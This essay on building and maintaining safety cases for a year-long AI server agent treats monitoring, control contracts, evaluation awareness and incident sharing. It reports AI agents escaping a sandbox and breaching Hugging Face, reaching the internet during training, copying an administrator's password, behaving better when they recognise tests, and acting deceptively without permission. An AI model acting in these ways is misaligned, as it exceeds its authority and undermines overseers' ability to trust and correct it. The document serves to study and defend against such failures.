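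None of this establishes that incentives caused researchers to choose short tests. Researchers might run the same short experiment because a year-long one would delay a paper, because the model would be obsolete by the end, or because nobody could label the results. Telling these reasons apart would require evidence about researchers' choices, such as long studies they proposed and then abandoned. If incentives are an important cause, they will probably persist unless customers, funders or regulators start asking for long-run evidence.

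### Whether present harms should come first

The current balance of research may also be roughly right. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, argues that AI safety should prioritize risks that people can already measure and reduce, while continuing to watch for unlikely catastrophes. She mainly objects to the view that AI safety means preventing human extinction, but much of her argument also applies to the choice between making today's agents more reliable and studying what future agents might do after years of work.

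Kasirzadeh points out that other fields made technology safer in small steps. Early aircraft inspections developed over decades into strict airworthiness rules as engineers learned from failures. Work on observable failures also lets governments act without first agreeing on how likely extinction is. If people see safety work bring benefits now, they may be more willing to support work on distant risks. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that present-day fixes won't work on a superintelligent system. She replies that AI standards could evolve as aircraft standards did, though she accepts that AI presents fundamentally different challenges.

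This is a strong case when the risk over a long period is simply the sum of many short-term risks. Suppose the server agent handles *n* jobs in a year, each with a probability *p* of a serious violation when the agent starts afresh. Let *A* be any extra hazard that builds up through its notes, its growing permissions or changes in its surroundings. The total hazard for the year is approximately

$$H = np + A.$$

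If *A* is zero, reducing *p* reduces the annual risk in the same proportion. With 20,000 jobs and a *p* of four in a million, *H* is 0.08, above the company's limit of 0.0513. Halving *p* brings *H* down to 0.04, so the agent meets the guarantee. Researchers could achieve all of this with short tests, and a year-long study would mostly confirm what they already knew.

If *A* is 0.06, the agent fails to meet the guarantee even when *p* is zero. No short test that starts with an empty history would reveal this. The Patriot's clock error and the loss of rules through context compaction are both hazards of this kind. The disagreement about priorities therefore depends partly on how large *A* is for real agents, and nobody has measured it over a year.

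The comparison with aircraft has limits too. An aircraft design can stay in service for decades, so engineers can apply what they learn from one failure to the same design, but AI developers may replace a model several times within a year. Learning from failures also works only if people notice them and can recover, so it is a poor strategy for an agent that can delete the only copy of something valuable.

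Kasirzadeh's practical proposals are nonetheless useful for long runs. She recommends monitoring systems after release, a confidential database of near-misses modelled on the one in aviation, and independent bodies to audit models and repeat experiments. All of these would help a server agent's owner in the eleventh month as well as in the first week, and once agents routinely work for a year, failures that late will be present harms.

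Short tests can catch some failures that first appear in long runs, once somebody understands those failures. Examining a single clock tick would reveal the Patriot's fault, and one round of compaction can reveal a lost rule. Short tests can help a great deal in making agents safe over long periods, but somebody has to watch a long run first to find out which tests are missing.

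## Combining the evidence in a safety case, and the research still missing

No single kind of evidence can show that the server agent will be safe for a year. The proofs cover the gate rather than the agent, most experiments last hours or days, and incident reports rarely include how much the systems were used. Safety engineers combine such partial evidence in a safety case. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but the debate about applying them to the most advanced AI systems is still new, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

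A safety case starts with a claim, divides it into sub-claims, gives evidence for each, and explains why the sub-claims together establish the claim. Suppose the claim is that at least one copy of the customer records will survive the year. One sub-claim, supported by a proof, is that the gate never deletes the last copy. Another is that users and programs can delete copies only through the gate, supported by a list of every account with permission to delete files and a report from a hired attacker who failed to get round the gate. The argument is that if every deletion goes through the gate, and the gate always leaves at least one copy, at least one copy will survive.

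Setting the case out like this makes it easier to attack. A reviewer might accept both sub-claims and still point out that a fire could destroy both copies without anyone asking to delete them. The company would then have to add a sub-claim that the copies are in different buildings.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also includes scope, the conditions under which the case holds. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) explains that engineers first draw a boundary between the system and its environment, then state the conditions in which the system will operate. Long argues that these methods run into unsolved scientific problems when applied to advanced AI. The server agent shows how this could happen on a small scale. It writes scripts that keep running on the company's machines, so by June its environment includes scripts it wrote itself.

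### When a safety case expires

A safety case describes the agent as it was when the company approved it, but the agent's notes, users and servers keep changing. According to Long, safety assurance runs from the start of development until the owner retires the system. A "dynamic safety case" is one that engineers keep revising as evidence comes in from operation. For the server agent, such a case needs conditions that void it and a date by which the company must renew it.

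Some of these conditions are single events, such as a new model, a change in how the harness compacts the agent's history, or a tool with wider permissions. Others are gradual, such as a rise in the number of forbidden deletions the agent attempts. Suppose the gate refuses an average of two a month, and the company decides that seven or more refusals in a month will void the case. If the attempts are independent and the rate hasn't changed, the count will reach seven in about one month in 220. If the rate has risen to ten a month, it will reach seven in 87 percent of months.

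The renewal date protects against changes that nobody notices, so it should depend on how long the oldest tested copies ran. If no test lasted longer than 90 days, the safety case should expire on day 90, even if the agent has a perfect record. The company could then renew the case using evidence from copies that have run for longer, or restart the agent with empty notes. A restart returns the agent to an age that the tests covered, but it doesn't undo what the agent has already done to the servers.

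The company also has to decide in advance how to restrict the agent when the case lapses, because the expiry date offers no protection if the agent keeps all its permissions. For example, the agent might still be allowed to read files but not change them until a person has reviewed the case.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation to be required before any reinforcement-learning run for its most capable models continues. OpenAI describes a full safety case as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

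The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to avoid rewarding models for cheating, to attack their own sandboxes using partly trained models, and to store transcripts where nobody can edit them. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the operational practices. thezvi doubts that even the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. thezvi would also count an attempted violation as an incident even when safeguards prevent it.

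The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. A safety case that followed them perfectly would therefore cover none of the server agent's year. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases, and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. This brings deployment into the process, but approving a model for release is not a claim that it will be safe for any particular length of time.

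Anthropic makes a broader argument in the Risk Reports it publishes under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In the first report under the current version of the policy, it set out to evaluate how much catastrophic risk its systems pose, given their capabilities and its safeguards. An earlier trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the models in use that summer carried a very low but not fully negligible risk of autonomous actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR reviewed that report independently. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic again found the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and expected to need faster progress on safeguards to keep it low.

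According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August 2026 report covers events up to 15 July. Knowing when the evidence ends does not establish how long the conclusion stays valid. The reports also concern catastrophes, so a server agent could destroy one company's records without contradicting their conclusions.

Part of the August argument divides misalignment risk by whether the harm follows one of eight listed pathways and whether the misalignment arises naturally or somebody engineers it. Anthropic argues that two of the resulting categories carry little risk, but *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, calls those arguments unsatisfying. This is a common weakness in safety cases, because evidence about the listed pathways can't rule out an unlisted one, which outside reviewers might find. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit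 Trust, a body that helps govern the company, to request an external review of a Risk Report, but thezvi notes that the Trust did not request one for the August report.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) opposes making safety cases the main control on AI development. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under pressure to let development continue, so companies might carry on as before with the auditors' approval. Westover also objects that blocking only dangerous deployments would leave companies free to develop dangerous techniques that somebody could steal.

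This is a serious objection to a case that depends on knowing a very capable model's goals. The server agent's case can rely partly on limits outside the model, and the company can refuse to deploy the agent, which wouldn't stop anyone's research. But the pressure Westover describes exists there too, since the manager who approves the case may also be the one who wants to spend less on technicians.

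### The server agent's case for one year

The company's claim is that there is at least a 95 percent chance that the agent takes no irreversible action outside its authority during the year. Let *a* be the expected number of such actions it attempts, *b* the share that get past the limits on its authority, and *m* the share of those that nobody catches in time to reverse. The expected number of serious violations is then

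$$H = a\,b\,m,$$

which has to stay below 0.0513. If the agent makes 20 attempts in the year, one in 20 gets past the limits, and the company fails to reverse one in 20 of those, *H* is 0.05 and the agent just meets the guarantee.

The multiplication is misleading if *m* comes from tests on ordinary violations. An action unusual enough to get past the gate may also get past the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the actions that get past the gate, *H* rises to 0.5, and the chance of a year without a serious violation falls to about 61 percent.

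The case has five sub-claims. The three about rules, age and tests concern *a*, the one about authority concerns *b*, and the one about catching violations concerns *m*.

| Sub-claim | Status | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't take irreversible actions outside its authority | Partly supported | Proofs about gates and small sets of actions | Actions that no rule covers |
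| Its rules survive compaction and learning | Partly supported | Restoring lost rules prevented violations in short experiments | Thousands of compactions and months of notes |
| Its hazard rate does not rise with age | Unsupported | No measurement over a year | Repeated long runs |
| Its behaviour in tests represents its behaviour in use | Unsupported | Models are less likely to misbehave when they recognise a test, which counts against the claim | Tests that the agent can't distinguish from work |
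| People or software catch violations while they are reversible | Partly supported | Fast alerts in a few cases | Unknown miss rates |

### Limits on the agent's authority

The gate protects the records from deletion, but not from everything else the agent might do. Zhu and Wang have built a more general control for actions that are harmless one at a time but not in sequence. For example, it can let an agent select a new version of a program and then send customers to it only if someone records a review in between.

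In Zhu and Wang's design, a person first approves a structured contract that lists forbidden states, resource limits and permitted action sequences. When the agent creates or changes a subgoal, it must supply evidence that everything the subgoal could lead to stays within the contract. A checker outside the model verifies this evidence, then checks each action again just before it takes effect. If the checker can't reach a decision, it blocks the action.

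The design prevented every forbidden state in 48 cases where the agent's plan had drifted, and allowed all 48 harmless counterparts to finish. The drifted cases weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, they would only put an upper bound of about 6 percent on the failure rate. The proofs are stronger evidence, but they assume that every relevant action goes through the checker and that the contract's model of the system is sound. Zhu and Wang also don't address how to turn an instruction such as "look after the servers" into a contract.

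Research is still needed on how much of a real administrator's work such a contract can cover. Researchers could take a year of a company's records, write a contract using the first six months, and replay the other six. They would count the harmless jobs the contract blocked, while a separate team tried to destroy or leak data without breaking its rules. If the team failed and the contract blocked 1 percent of jobs, a technician would have about four blocked jobs a week to review. At 10 percent, the technician would have about 38, and the company would be tempted to loosen the rules. ARIA's teams, which build verified software for others to attack, have started on the security side of this problem.

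### Rules, notes and the agent's age

Serious violations should be too rare to show how the hazard rate changes with age, so researchers could count near-misses instead, such as deletions that the gate refuses. Suppose 60 copies each look after a different simulated company for a year, and together make 30 forbidden attempts in the first month and 30 in the twelfth. If the attempts are independent, the researchers can be 95 percent confident that the rate of attempts has risen by no more than about 53 percent. Tightening the gate or the monitor could compensate for an increase of that size. At $4,000 per copy, the models would cost $240,000.

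Starting the copies in different months would let the researchers separate the effect of age from the effect of changes in the requests. Each month, they could also duplicate every copy, erase the duplicate's notes, and give both the same jobs. If the copies with notes attempted forbidden actions more often, the notes would be the likely cause.

Akkil and colleagues have built much of what such an experiment needs. Their *Emergence World* platform can run for any length of time without losing its state, records every action, and can stage shocks such as phishing attacks or infrastructure failures. Their first open question is whether behaviour measured in a short evaluation persists over weeks or months of operation. They can't answer this from their published comparison because it includes only one 15-day run of each town.

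A year is too long to wait for every new model, so researchers also need a tested way to predict late behaviour from early behaviour. After 30 days, they could publish a predicted maximum for each copy's forbidden attempts over the next 11 months, then check whether it held. If 59 independent runs all stayed within their predicted maximums, the researchers could be 95 percent confident that the method fails less than 5 percent of the time. The runs would need to use different models and harnesses, since 59 copies of one agent might all be easy to predict for the same reason. Erik Jones and colleagues have tested forecasts over larger numbers of queries, but forecasts over longer runs would need separate testing.

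Knowing what causes a failure could let researchers test for it in less time. If the loss of rules depends on the number of compactions, a test can run through a year's 5,000 compactions in about 12 days at 100 tokens per second. Researchers could give the agent harmless rules at the start and check whether it follows them at 300 random points. If it passed every check, and the checks were independent, they could put an upper bound of about 1 percent on the share of the year in which a rule was missing. Chen's experiments were a first step, with up to four rounds of compaction. The agent would also have to accumulate realistic notes during the test, because even if a rule survives, the agent can instead follow hundreds of examples of quickly granting requests.

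### Tests that represent real use

One way to deal with evaluation awareness is to make tests so realistic that nothing distinguishes them from work. A classifier can measure how close a test comes. Suppose the best possible classifier sees an equal mix of real and test situations and labels a share *r* of them correctly. For any behaviour, the agent's probabilities of showing it in real use and in tests then satisfy

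$$|p_{\text{real}}-p_{\text{test}}|\le 2r-1.$$

If the classifier is right 51 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent, the two probabilities differ by at most 2 percentage points. That limit is far too loose, because the company can accept an average risk of only about 2.6 in a million per job. Guaranteeing a difference that small would require the classifier's accuracy to be below 50.00013 percent, which no feasible experiment could confirm. Making tests look realistic is therefore useful but can't establish the sub-claim alone.

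A better design would use real requests. A second copy of the agent would receive every request the working agent receives, but its commands would go to duplicates of the servers. Researchers could leave an administrator's password on a duplicate server, in a place where technicians actually leave them. The sub-claim would gain strong support if both copies attempted forbidden actions at the same rate over several months, and the second copy responded the same way to real and planted passwords. The method would work less well for long conversations, because the staff would be replying to the working agent rather than the second copy.

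OpenAI's replay of its long-running model in recreated work environments was a start in this direction. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September guidelines also tell developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further progress. These thresholds can stop a developer from relying on a compromised test, but the developer still has to find a better one.

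### Catching violations in time

OpenAI has published more about the speed of its monitoring than about how much it misses. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that examines a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. If an alert suggests a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

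When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack, its new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* also reports a real case from September, in which a model reached the internet during training. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

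These times are short enough to interrupt an attack that lasts for days, but a command that deletes the customer records may take less than a second. The company's best protection against such a command is to delay permanent deletion, for example by moving deleted records to storage that the agent can't reach and keeping them for 90 days. That would have been long enough even for the false police tip that went undetected for 72 days. A recovery period can't help if the agent sends the records to an outsider, so the limits on its authority have to prevent that.

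Two detections in two cases are compatible with a miss rate of up to 78 percent. OpenAI also already knew about the Hugging Face attack when it built the system. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

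A company could measure its monitor's miss rate by secretly staging violations, provided that the people staging them did not build the monitor. If the monitor caught 59 out of 59 independent violations, the company could be 95 percent confident that the miss rate was below 5 percent. Showing that it was below 1 percent would require catching about 300 out of 300. The staged violations should include slow ones, such as a permission that the agent acquires in March and misuses in August. METR's researcher at Anthropic began this kind of work by playing the part of a misbehaving model, but did not produce a miss rate for ordinary use.

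The measurement would also go out of date as models become more capable. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, have proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set capability level. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the requirements for the first level would focus on how well people can monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

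### Shared records and successor systems

No single company is likely to run enough server agents to measure their risk at every age. About 700 copies would have to complete each month of operation without a serious violation to show that the risk in that month stays within a twelfth of the year's limit. A few large providers could reach that number by pooling their records. Each record would need to list the model, the harness, the permissions, the number of hours at each age, and any incidents or near-misses.

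Incident counts are easier to find than the number of hours agents have worked. Singh reports that OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but not how long the agents had worked. NIST's plans for sharing information about incidents are one opportunity to ask for these hours. In the UK, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) is another. AISI thinks that progress in capabilities has outpaced several risk management practices, and it plans to develop better ones with the industry, though it does not seek to make them compulsory.

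Replacing the agent's model invalidates most of the evidence about its behaviour, but not the proof about the gate. Before the switch, the company could run the new model on copies of the current notes and give it 300 staged temptations. If it attempted nothing forbidden, the rate per temptation would probably be below 1 percent. An agent that met 20 similar temptations a year would then average at most about 0.2 forbidden attempts a year, well below the 20 assumed in the company's calculation. Menon and colleagues began this research by giving models the histories of agents that had already drifted.

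The company should compare each new model with the first one as well as with the one before it. If it replaces the model every month and accepts a 5 percent rise in the rate of forbidden attempts each time, the rate will be about 80 percent higher after 12 replacements, even though every comparison with the previous model looked acceptable.

### Whether a guarantee is the wrong aim

OpenAI bases its safety strategy largely on iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages and learning from what happens. *On OpenAI's safety and alignment philosophy* quotes the company's argument that steady improvement lets society adapt to AI, while real use reveals threats and guides later safeguards. OpenAI says its experience with the long-running model reinforced this view. No fixed set of tests could have anticipated every failure, and after OpenAI trained the model to do better on tests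 based on observed failures, it also behaved more safely in use.

This is a good argument against a safety case that the company never revises, but a guarantee is still necessary. The company with the server agent has to decide on the first day whether to let the agent delete files, and it will need some reason to think the first failure won't be a disaster. OpenAI accepts part of this point in *How we think about safety and alignment*, where it says the best time to act is before risks fully materialise.

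In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, with organisations giving systems more authority only after they have performed well in lower-stakes uses. Because nobody can predict which dangers will matter most, they favour resilience, preparing society to limit and recover from harm whatever form it takes. They are wary of policies that would restrict advanced AI to a few companies, partly because this would create single points of failure.

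Resilience measures would help the server agent's owner immediately, because they don't require a theory of the agent's goals or a year of testing. Backups that the agent can't reach would protect the records even if every assumption about the agent was wrong, and staff who still know how to run the servers could take over from it. If different companies used different models, one misleading security notice would be less likely to make all their agents fail together.

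Extending trust gradually, by allowing an agent longer runs after it behaves well in short ones, is less dependable. The agent that copied the administrator's password would have behaved perfectly in every short run, so its owner would have given it a longer one.

Both approaches depend on failures that people can see and recover from. Suppose a developer needs to learn from five failures to correct a fault, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of being irreversible. The chance that at least one is irreversible is 41 percent. If the fault also takes 11 months to appear and the developer releases a new model every two months, five newer models will be out before anyone sees the first failure. Iteration works much better for faults that appear early, such as those that tests can detect before release. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it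 was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

Resilience can make a guarantee easier to achieve by reducing the number of irreversible actions. With protected backups, the company can restore deleted records, though this may be expensive, so it no longer needs a tight bound on how often the agent tries to delete them. Sending the records to an outsider would still be irreversible, as would many actions by agents that control money, machinery or laboratories. For those actions, the company needs good evidence before the agent starts, because it can't count on a second attempt.
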